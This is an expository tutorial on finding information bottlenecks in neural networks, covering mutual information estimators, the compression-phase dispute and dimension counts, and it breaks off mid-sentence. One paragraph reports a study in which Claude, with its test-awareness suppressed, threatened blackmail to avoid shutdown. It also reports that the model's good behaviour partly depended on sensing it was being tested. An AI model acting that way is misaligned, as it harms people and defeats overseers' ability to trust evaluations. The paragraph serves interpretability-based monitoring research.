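# Finding information bottlenecks in neural networks and reading what they show

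## What a bottleneck is and why researchers look for one

An information bottleneck in a neural network is a narrow place that the information needed for some task has to pass through. It may be a layer with few units, a handful of directions inside a wide layer, or a small set of components that the network fails without. Researchers look for bottlenecks because they are easier to examine than a whole network. A bottleneck's contents also show what the network relies on, provided that everything the task needs goes through it, and most of the work is in confirming that condition.

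### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or a stretch of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, write the plainest design as

$$h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k).$$

Layer $k$ multiplies the previous list $h_{k-1}$ by a table of weights $W_k$, adds constants $b_k$, and applies a fixed curve $\sigma$, the activation function, to each result. The resulting numbers for a given input are the layer's activations, and the number of activations is its width. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's predictions are close to the correct answers. Designers choose the widths and the connections, but nobody chooses what the activations in the middle come to represent.

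Many networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output so that signals can go round the block. The transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, has them throughout. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

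$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block has added its part. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have written. Its width runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and what a block writes there stays unless a later block deletes it.

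### Three kinds of bottleneck

The word "bottleneck" covers three different things in this literature, and it pays to keep them apart.

A built-in bottleneck is a part of a network that the designer makes narrow before training. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) summarises an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues restricted the number of neurons in the second layer of an image classifier, a layer that stood for the output of the retina. They wanted to see how this would affect what the network learned. After training on greyscale images, the early layers had filters that compare a spot with its surroundings, and the later layers had filters for oriented edges.

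A learned bottleneck forms during training, in a layer that was designed to be wide. The transformer in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, but after training it uses only about 190 of them, and more or less the same ones at every depth.

A functional bottleneck is a small part of the network whose removal destroys performance on a task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an example in Claude called the J-space, a set of activation patterns that are each linked to a word the model could say. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents at every point in a text, Claude still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

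A network can have one of these without the others. The 768-dimensional model has no thin layer. Conversely, a designer can add a thin layer with a skip connection around it, and training may then route the task through the skip connection, so that deleting the thin layer doesn't hurt performance. The full J-space paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, points out that the word-linked directions outnumber the dimensions of the stream and may together span all of it. The J-space is small because only a few of those directions are strongly active at a time, which someone could easily miss by only counting the dimensions in use.

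### Counting bits

A layer's width is a poor guide to how much information it carries. A single activation that takes four distinct values can identify one of four inputs, and a thousand activations that all rise and fall together may carry no more information than one of them. Information theory provides a measure that does not depend on the number of units.

Suppose a network sees four pictures equally often: a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. Call the picture $X$. Its entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which picture came up,

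$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

which here is 2 bits, one for the colour and one for the shape. The task is to name the shape, $Y$, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, define it through a ratio: how often two values occur together, divided by how often they would do so if the variables were independent. Mutual information is the average of that ratio's logarithm,

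$$I(X;Y) = \text{average of } \log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)\,p(x)}.$$

For the pictures, knowing the picture determines the shape, so only four pairs of picture and shape are possible. Each has probability 1/4, while $p(x)\,p(y)$ is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2, its base-2 logarithm is 1, and the average over the pairs is 1 bit. If two variables are independent, the ratio is 1 for every pair and the mutual information is zero. A variable's mutual information with itself is its entropy.

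Now let $T$ be the activations of some layer. Depending on what training has done, that layer might keep any of the following.

| What $T$ keeps | $I(X;T)$, bits about the picture | $I(T;Y)$, bits about the shape |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| colour only | 1 | 0 |
| shape only | 1 | 1 |
| colour and shape | 2 | 1 |

The last column gives the task-relevant information, which is the part of $T$'s information about the input that helps predict the target. The second and third rows compress the picture equally, but only one is useful for predicting the target. These quantities are difficult to estimate for real activations, but the definitions are the same.

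### Why the narrow place has to be a cut

If three variables form a chain $X \to T \to Y$, so that $Y$ depends on $X$ only through $T$, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;T).$$

This is the data processing inequality. No operation on $T$, however clever, can put back information about $X$ that $T$ has lost.

Applying it to a network takes some care, because $Y$ can mean two things: the correct answer, and the network's prediction, usually written $\hat{Y}$. The correct answer belongs with the input. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, set out the whole chain as $Y - X - T - \hat{Y}$, and two inequalities follow from it:

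$$I(Y;T) \le I(Y;X) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;T).$$

The first holds for any activations, since the network computes all of them from the input. The second makes a bottleneck worth finding, because it means that whatever the network gets right about the answer must be present in $T$. It holds only if $T$ is a cut, a set of activations that every path from input to output crosses.

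If $T$ is not a cut, $I(Y;\hat{Y})$ can exceed $I(T;Y)$. Suppose $T$ is a layer that keeps only the colour of each picture, and a skip connection carries the shape past it to the output. Then $I(T;Y)$ is zero, yet the network names every shape correctly and $I(Y;\hat{Y})$ is 1 bit. Anyone who mistook $T$ for a cut would wrongly conclude that the network had solved the task without information about the shape.

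Lee and Bajić measured something like this in a U-Net, a network that outlines objects in images (here, cell nuclei) and has long skip connections from its early layers to its late ones. In a plain chain of layers, information about the input can only fall with depth. In the U-Net, their estimates rose again early in training at the four layers where skip connections rejoin the main path. They used the estimates to predict which connections the network could spare. Without the outermost connection, the network reached full accuracy about as fast as the original. Without the outer two, it needed around 8,000 passes through the training data instead of 2,000 to 3,000, and without three it had not reached full accuracy after 10,000. So a low estimate at the bottom of the "U" is valid for those layers, but it sets no limit on what reaches the output.

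In a plain chain of layers, every complete layer is a cut, so, as Tishby and Zaslavsky wrote, information about $Y$ lost in one layer is lost to all later ones. Kolchinsky and colleagues allow a cut to be any set of neurons that separates the inputs from the predicted outputs, meaning that once those neurons' activations are known, the input provides no further information about the prediction.

In a transformer, a single attention block or MLP is not a cut. Blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so any component's output can influence any later component without passing through the layers between, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. The residual stream at one token position is generally not a cut either, because later attention blocks can fetch information from earlier positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) states as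 a proposition that the stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions in a standard transformer. A cut at a given depth is therefore the stream at all positions together. For a 768-dimensional model reading a thousand tokens, that is 768,000 numbers, so the cut is not narrow by count. Liang and colleagues leave open whether this cut catches every path in newer designs that share attention data across layers or run several streams side by side.

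The residual stream can still be narrow compared with the number of neurons that use it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream, and as many again will read from it. They call activations in this position "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret. A bottleneck can therefore be hard to read even when it is narrow and all the information passes through it.

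### The information bottleneck objective

The phrase "information bottleneck" comes from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), which doesn't involve neural networks. The paper asks how best to summarize a signal when one cares about a particular target. Its example is speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave but keeps all the information about which words the speaker said. Which information is relevant depends on the target, so the same transcript would be a bad summary if the target were the speaker's identity.

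In the notation used here, their answer is to choose the $T$ that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term penalizes each bit that $T$ keeps about the input, and the second rewards each bit that $T$ keeps about the target. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At $\beta = 0$ only the first term matters, and the best summary maps every input to the same point. As $\beta$ grows, the best summary can make finer distinctions between inputs, as long as they help predict the target.

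For the four pictures, keeping nothing scores 0, keeping the colour scores 1, keeping the shape scores $1 - \beta$, and keeping both scores $2 - \beta$. Keeping nothing gives the lowest score when $\beta$ is below 1, and keeping the shape gives the lowest for every $\beta$ above 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that this is typical of tasks where the input determines the answer, as it does in most image classification. A copy of the label is then optimal over the whole useful range of $\beta$, so a representation can be perfect by this measure and reveal nothing about how the network arrived at the answer. They also note that the usual training procedure for classifiers in effect optimizes only the second term. It doesn't explicitly reward a network for discarding information, so whether trained networks compress anyway has to be measured.

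### What a small passage offers

Tishby and colleagues argued that understanding a signal requires both predicting the target from it and specifying which of its features play a role in the prediction. If a network has a small cut, those features have to be in the cut, so researchers can start looking for them there.

A bottleneck can help show whether a network relies on a spurious cue. Suppose the training set contains only red circles and blue squares. A network that learned colour and a network that learned shape would make identical predictions on this data, and the narrow layer in each would carry exactly 1 bit about the target, so no score on the data could distinguish them. Recolouring a circle blue would distinguish them, because it would change the narrow layer's activations and the answer only in the network that learned colour.

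Some researchers design the bottleneck so that people can read it. A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction using only a layer of concepts that humans have named in advance, so a person can inspect the concepts and intervene on them. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy suffers when the chosen concepts leave out something the task needs. Later versions widen the layer to recover the accuracy, but then information that nobody can interpret leaks in alongside the named concepts.

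Researchers look for bottlenecks in language models because they want a small part of the network to monitor. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is also having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it had written a word. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being tested, the model did threaten blackmail some of the time, so its good behaviour had depended partly on signs of a test that would be absent in real deployment. The J-space is a small part of the network, but it is not a cut that all information must pass through. Most of the model's processing happens outside it, so a concept that doesn't appear there may still affect the model's behaviour.

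These conditions suggest an order of work. The first step is to state the task and the candidate cut, and to check on the network's diagram that every path crosses it. The second is to measure how many bits or dimensions the activations there use. A measurement shows what is present but not whether the network uses it, so the third step is to remove or replace part of the activations and see how the output changes. Reading the contents makes sense only once it is clear that they matter to the output. The last step is to check the architecture, because a skip connection, an activation function or a normalisation step can make a bottleneck appear where no information has been lost, or hide one that exists.

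## Estimating how much information a layer carries

Mutual information is easy to work out by hand for four pictures and a layer that keeps their colour, shape or both. For a trained network, researchers have to estimate it from recorded activations. The exact value is the same for almost every layer, so every practical estimator first blurs the activations in some way, and most disagreements in this field have been about this blurring.

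### Why the exact value is uninformative

Suppose a layer has one unit, whose activation is 0.900 for the red circle, 0.901 for the blue circle, 0.100 for the red square and 0.101 for the blue square. The four values are all different, so anyone who knew the activation exactly would know the picture, and $I(X;T)$ is the full 2 bits. Colour contributes as much to this total as shape does, even though it changes the activation by only 0.001 and shape changes it by 0.8, because mutual information depends on whether two activations differ and not on how far apart they are.

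Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how general the problem is. It affects any network that has no randomness and a strictly increasing activation function, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. For all but a vanishingly small set of weights, such a network gives different inputs different activations. On a dataset of $N$ distinct, equally likely inputs, it follows that

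$$I(X;T) = H(X) = \log_2 N$$

at every layer and at every moment of training. For 4,096 inputs this is 12 bits, or 8.3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the inputs vary continuously, the value is infinite, because an activation with unlimited decimal places can hold unlimited information. Making the layer narrower doesn't help, since even one unit has room for all those digits.

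The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a partial exception. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns every negative number into zero, so it can permanently erase the difference between two inputs. But this happens only if both inputs produce the same output at every unit in the layer, which is unlikely when the layer is wide.

### Language models keep the whole prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token, are injective. This means that, with probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last token position. The result holds even though attention mixes many tokens together and normalisation discards a vector's overall scale, both of which seem likely to lose information.

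The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. The model's components are all real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the prompts, in which an attention head passes the first mismatched token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final vector. A step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot collapse a region of weights with volume onto a set without any, so the probability stays zero after any finite number of steps.

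Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The theorem also covers only ordinary gradient descent, on all the data or in batches, and developers usually train language models with more elaborate methods, so the experiments are more direct evidence for those models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model they tested and found no collisions. Their threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations by working through the positions in order, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered a hundred 20-token prompts without an error, in about 28 seconds each. The algorithm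 needs the vectors at every position, and they had no efficient way to recover a prompt from the vector at the last position alone.

So exact mutual information does not fall at any layer of such a model, and cannot be used to find a bottleneck there. Nikolaou and colleagues also conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the input in the activations, the cause is not missing information. This is true of exact activations, but a later layer may not be able to detect a difference of 0.001, or may not use it.

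Computers also store numbers with limited precision. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers at each position. At 16 bits each, these can take at most $2^{12{,}288}$ different combinations, while its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $2^{15{,}992}$ prompts of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens. Some of those prompts must therefore share a final vector. This hardly matters in practice because almost all of them are gibberish, but it means that "lossless" strictly applies only to a model that computes with exact real numbers.

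### How binning works

The oldest remedy is to round the activations. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied it to a small network that learned to sort the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. Its hidden layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh units.

1. Run every input through the network and record the layer's activations.
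2. Divide the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, each about 0.067 wide.
3. Replace each activation with the number of its bin. A layer of three units then gives a string of three numbers, such as (4, 29, 17).
4. Count how many inputs produce each string, and divide by the total to get its probability.
5. Compute the entropy of the strings. Because the input fixes the string, this entropy is the estimate of $I(X;T)$.
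6. Count how often each string occurs with each class, and compute $I(T;Y)$ from those joint probabilities.

For the one-unit layer above, 0.900 and 0.901 both fall in bin 29, while 0.100 and 0.101 both fall in bin 17. The estimate is therefore 1 bit, which fits the impression that the layer keeps the shape and drops the colour. With bins 0.0005 wide, the estimate would go back to 2 bits. Nothing in the network makes either bin width more correct, since the network doesn't round to either.

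Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 2017 network with different bin widths. As the bins shrank, the curves flattened at 8.3 nats, the entropy of the 4,096 inputs. The rises and falls seen with wide bins therefore couldn't have been changes in the true mutual information.

Binning also fails as layers get wider. Two units with 30 bins each allow 900 strings, and twelve units allow about $5\times10^{17}$. With only 4,096 inputs, nearly every input can end up with its own string, and the estimate is then at its maximum regardless of what the layer has learned. Even a small language model has 768 dimensions, and binning is useless there without further simplification.

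### The dispute over compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the two estimates during training for 50 networks with different random starting weights. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands more passes, the layers slowly lost information about the input. The researchers called this the compression phase and believed it was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Each training update uses a random batch of examples, and once the error is small, the updates are mostly noise. They argued that this noise would cause the layers to lose information the task doesn't need.

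Saxe et al. (2018) reran the experiment with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and got the same result. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

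To find the cause, they studied a single hidden unit that multiplies its input by a weight $w$ and applies tanh. As training makes the weights larger, more inputs land on the flat ends of the curve, where very different inputs give almost equal outputs. The table shows this effect for four equally likely inputs (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), using the 30 bins of the 2017 study.

| Weight $w$ | Activations $\tanh(wx)$ | Bins | Estimated $I(X;T)$ |
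|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050, 0.100, 0.149, 0.197 | 16, 17, 18, 18 | 1.5 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.245, 0.462, 0.635, 0.762 | 19, 22, 25, 27 | 2 bits |
| 2 | 0.762, 0.964, 0.995, 0.999 | 27, 30, 30, 30 | 0.81 bits |
| 5 | 0.987, and three values above 0.999 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 bits |

The estimate rises and then falls, as in the two phases, though the unit has learned nothing and its four activations remain distinct at every weight. A ReLU unit with a weight of 5 would output 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, which bins of the same width separate easily. Compression appeared with tanh, which can't destroy information, but not with ReLU, which can.

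Testing the rest of the theory, Saxe and colleagues found that tanh networks compressed just as much when every update was computed from the whole training set, which removes the randomness. They also found that compression and good performance on new data did not always occur together. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, while ReLU networks generalised well without compressing.

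In one experiment, they trained a network with no activation function on a task where 30 of the inputs were relevant and 70 were pure noise. The hidden layer's total information about the input rose during training, with no compression phase, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. Someone looking for bottlenecks can therefore miss a layer that is discarding irrelevant information if they measure only the total.

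*Information Bottleneck* (2021), a later attempt to settle this heated argument, quotes a response saying that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Later experiments did not clearly support either side. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several reports of compression in ReLU networks, including one where it appeared only under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a review that concluded that networks more likely don't compress.

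### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues changed the network so that the question had a proper answer. They added a small amount of random noise to every hidden unit, during training as well as afterwards:

$$T_\ell = f_\ell(T_{\ell-1}) + Z_\ell, \qquad Z_\ell \sim \mathcal N(0,\beta^2 \mathbf I).$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the layer's usual computation and $\beta$ is the size of the noise (unrelated to the trade-off parameter of the bottleneck objective). With this noise, both the network and the researcher have difficulty telling apart two activations that are much closer together than $\beta$. $I(X;T)$ is therefore finite and can change. Its value is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart despite the noise.

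Their minimal example has one tanh unit and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where the first three belong to one class and the last to the other. While all four activations remain distinguishable despite the noise, the unit carries 2 bits. If training pushes the first three together until the noise makes them indistinguishable, it carries 0.81 bits, just enough to identify the class. In larger networks, too, the measured information fell as the activations for each class clustered more tightly and rose as they spread out, whether or not there was a compression phase.

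Goldfeld and colleagues then found the same clustering in networks without noise, and found that the binned estimate measures it. So the 2017 experiments had detected a real effect, in which inputs of the same class draw together, but the layers had not lost information about the input. Like Saxe and colleagues, they found evidence that compression may not be what makes networks generalise.

### When the input determines the label

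Even with a perfect estimator, measuring $I(T;Y)$ layer by layer reveals very little when the input determines the label, as Kolchinsky and colleagues showed. If a plain chain of layers classifies every example correctly, $I(T;Y)$ equals $H(Y)$ at every layer, and the layers can differ only in how much information they keep about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported a trade-off across successive layers between information kept about the input and information kept about the label. This was possible in their experiment because they had deliberately made the labels slightly random.

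Such tasks have uninteresting optima besides a plain copy of the label. For example, $T$ could copy the correct label with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise output zero. Changing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives an optimal trade-off at every level of compression up to a full copy of the label, yet this $T$ never groups similar inputs together and compresses only by discarding everything some of the time.

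Kolchinsky and colleagues saw a milder version of this on MNIST, in a network with a noisy two-unit bottleneck. With the usual objective, adjusting the weight on compression gave only three solutions: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and total collapse. Squaring the compression term also gave intermediate solutions, in which the network merged several digits into one cluster. In one run it kept 1 and 7 separate and grouped the other eight digits together. Other runs at the same setting produced different groupings, so the clusters are little evidence of which digits look alike.

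### Three repairs and what each assumes

Adding noise makes the quantity well defined, but the researcher must choose how much to add. In digit classifiers, Goldfeld and colleagues found that small amounts had little effect on accuracy: the networks made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 at $\beta=0.1$ and 86 at $\beta=0.2$, but 2,200 at $\beta=0.5$. If a researcher adds noise only for the measurement, to a network trained without it, the estimate is harder to justify because it depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all the activations of a ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten doesn't change the function the network computes, but the same noise then blurs the activations much less and the estimate goes up. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the layer's width. For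 one small network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, although the estimate had stabilised by 4 million.

Another option is to use a network whose activations can take only a limited set of values. *Information Bottleneck* does this with quantised networks, which store activations at low precision. The bins are then part of the network, so the mutual information can be computed exactly. According to *The learning phases in NN*, compression showed up consistently only in the output layer. This method assumes that the precision of the hardware is the precision that matters for the task. That is doubtful in wide layers, where even coarse values have more than enough combinations for each input to have a different one.

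The third repair changes the question. Usable information is the information that a decoder of a stated kind can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y) = H(Y) - \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \text{average of } \bigl(-\log_2 f(y\mid t)\bigr).$$

$\mathcal V$ is the allowed family of decoders, and $f(y\mid t)$ is the probability that a decoder assigns to the correct answer given the activations. If the best decoder in the family always assigns the correct answer probability 1, the average is zero and all of $H(Y)$ is usable. None of $H(Y)$ is usable if that decoder can only guess.

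Suppose a layer has one unit for colour and one for shape, and the task is to say whether the picture is a red circle or a blue square. The two units determine the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of them separates the two cases, so the best a linear decoder can do is give each answer a probability of one half, and the information usable by linear decoders is 0 bits. A small neural network could recover the full bit, and so could a linear decoder at the next layer if that layer stored the answer in a single unit.

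Usable information can rise with depth, unlike mutual information in a chain of layers. This makes it a better description of what a later layer could pick up, but a low value at one layer doesn't limit the values at later layers. Usable information also depends on the choice of decoder, which is a substantial assumption. Probes, the small models that researchers train to read properties off activations, estimate usable information, so their results depend on the same choice.

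*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accepts that language models are invertible when the inputs are restricted to real token sequences, but uses a stricter definition that requires someone to be able to find the inverse in practice. The prompt-recovery algorithm meets that standard when it has the model's weights and the activations at every position. A linear decoder with a single vector is much less able to recover the prompt, though the exact mutual information may be the same in both cases.

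### "Learning is Forgetting"

The compression phase returned in 2026, this time in large language models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, used an estimator that they could apply to models with billions of parameters. It scales each activation vector $z$ to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and compares it with 100 random directions $w_1,\dots,w_{100}$. The vector gets a share in each of them,

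$$p_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,w_i)/\varepsilon)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z,w_j)/\varepsilon)},$$

with larger shares for closer directions. This is binning with soft edges, and the temperature $\varepsilon$ sets how soft. Averaging the shares over all tokens gives one distribution for each layer, and the estimator takes its entropy, scaled so that the maximum is 1. To get the information about the input, it subtracts the average entropy that remains among vectors with the same label, and then averages over layers.

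Most prompts occur only once, so the label $X$ is the current token or a run of up to four tokens ending with it, rather than the whole prompt. $Y$ is the token or run of tokens that follows.

The main model studied was OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. On 10,000 samples of web text, its activations first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the input. The second phase began at about the time the model's prediction error started to level off. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The 1-billion version went through the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted away from the supposed optimum. Pythia 6.9B, which saw far less training data, was still in the first phase when training ended.

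Conklin and colleagues compared the estimates for 47 open models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$, where $Z$ is their symbol for the activations, correlated with performance at 0.52. Information about the following token had almost no correlation on its own (0.08). The strongest predictor was how much information the activations carried about which of two answers human raters had preferred (0.76). The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions.

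Some of the old objections don't apply to this work. Growing activations can't pile up in an end bin, as they did with tanh, because the estimator discards their length. The problem of the input determining the label hardly arises, since many different words can follow the same context. The two-phase pattern also appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and on two other datasets.

The objection about blurring still applies. If the activations identify the whole prompt, they also identify the current token, so the exact $I(X;Z)$ never changes. During training, the estimator becomes less able to separate tokens by direction at its chosen temperature. This is clustering in the sense of Goldfeld and colleagues, so "forgetting" is a misleading word for it. Conklin's companion essay, *i am, myself, a lossy compression* (2026), compares the process to saving a photo as a JPEG, which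 permanently discards colour detail that people barely notice. A language model's activations, however, still allow someone to recover the prompt exactly. Conklin and colleagues do say that their figures are for comparing models on the same data and are not the true entropies.

Conklin and colleagues' claim that models approach an optimal bound is less well supported than their two-phase finding. They couldn't compute the real bound for vocabularies of this size, so they used the line $I(X;Z)=I(Y;Z)$, reasoning that activations cannot carry more information about the target than about the input. That reasoning assumes the activations are related to the following text only through $X$. The assumption fails when $X$ is just the current token, because the activations also contain earlier context that helps predict what comes next. Some estimates for four-token runs appear to cross the line,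 which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

The 47 models come from six families, so they aren't independent cases. The correlation with benchmarks also can't show that compression causes better performance. Because the estimate is an average over layers, it can't show where in a model a bottleneck might be.

### A recipe that finds bottlenecks in any network

In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for bottlenecks in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer model for mathematics, while it solved school-level word problems. For each layer, they pooled the activations from all the problems and sampled up to 10,000 values. They rescaled these to range from 0 to 1, sorted them into 50 bins and computed the entropy of the histogram. They counted any layer below the 25th percentile of entropy as a bottleneck. Entropy was lowest in layers 19 to 27, which they took as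 agreeing with information bottleneck theory.

The percentile rule guarantees a positive result. A quarter of the layers fall below the 25th percentile unless some values are tied, so a 28-layer model has seven "bottlenecks" even if its weights are random and its layers barely differ. The same paper uses a similar rule to find "reasoning hops", which are layers where the change in activation size is above the 75th percentile. It reports 7.00 hops with and without step-by-step prompting, and also in a smaller model. Sahoo and colleagues treat this agreement as a finding about the models, but the cut-off alone would produce it.

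The rescaling makes the entropy sensitive to outliers. If 10,000 numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they fill the 50 bins equally, and the entropy is 5.64 bits. If one of the numbers is then changed to 100, each bin becomes about 2 units wide. The other 9,999 numbers now fit in the first bin, and the entropy drops to about 0.0015 bits, although the layer has lost almost no information. Language models do produce such extreme outliers. In this model, the low-entropy layers were also the ones where the average size of the activations rose sharply, which is consistent with a few growing outliers.

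Even with a better scale, the histogram would measure the wrong thing, because pooling the numbers discards which input and which unit each one came from. A layer of 50 units that each output their own fixed value, whatever the input, could score the maximum of 5.64 bits while carrying no information about the input. A layer of 20 units that each output −1 or 1 would score at most 1 bit, yet it could produce a different output for each of more than a million inputs.

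Sahoo and colleagues also tested the layers more directly, by adding noise to them one at a time and counting the wrong answers. Noise caused the most errors around layers 6 to 9 and at layer 13, well before the supposed bottlenecks. They suggest that the middle layers do the critical reasoning and the late ones refine it for output. A simpler explanation is that the entropy score had not located the layers that matter. An easy check would have been to run the same code on an untrained copy of the model, where it would also have reported seven bottlenecks.

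## Counting the dimensions a layer uses

Counting dimensions, unlike a histogram of pooled activations, keeps track of which unit produced each number. The activations for one input form a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the count is the number of directions in which the points for many inputs spread out. If the points from a 768-unit layer all lie close to a flat plane, the layer uses two dimensions. In a wide layer, this is much easier to calculate than mutual information, but several reasonable ways of counting can give results that differ by a factor of a hundred for the same activations.

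### Counts based on variance

Most methods start with the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together across inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the activation space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along one of these directions. The eigenvalues in descending order are the covariance spectrum.

The strictest count is the rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above zero. A trace of noise is enough to give a layer full rank, so researchers usually prefer a softer count, the participation ratio:

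$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $k$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio. It also cites a finding that a participation ratio of $k$ typically means the top $k$ directions hold 70 to 80% of the variance.

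Matrix-based entropy uses the shares $p_i$ that the squared singular values of the activation matrix have in their total. If the researcher has subtracted each unit's mean, these are the eigenvalues' shares of the variance. The entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and $2^S$ turns it into a count. Despite its name and its units, this is not the entropy of the activations, and it does not give the number of bits they carry about the input.

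The two counts treat small eigenvalues differently. Suppose one direction has half the variance and 50 others have 1% each. The rank is 51, the participation ratio is 3.9 and the entropy count is 14. The participation ratio mostly reflects the dominant direction, while the entropy count gives more weight to the 50 smaller ones.

### A count based on nearest neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface or curve that the data occupy. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced TwoNN, which estimates this number using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

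In $m$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^m$. The chance that the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first is therefore $\mu^{-m}$. If $F(\mu)$ is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$, then

$$m = -\frac{\log(1-F(\mu))}{\log \mu}.$$

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) averages this expression over all the points. It also gives a shortcut, which is to divide $\log 2$ by the logarithm of the median ratio. The median is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. It is 1.014 in 50 dimensions and 1.012 in 60, so high dimensions are hard to tell apart.

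The derivation of TwoNN makes the weak assumption that the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies TwoNN to transformers and describes it as robust to changes in density and curvature.

### Where the counts disagree

The difference between linear and nonlinear counts is easiest to see on a curve. Let a single number $\theta$ run from 0 to $2\pi$, and let a layer of 100 units output

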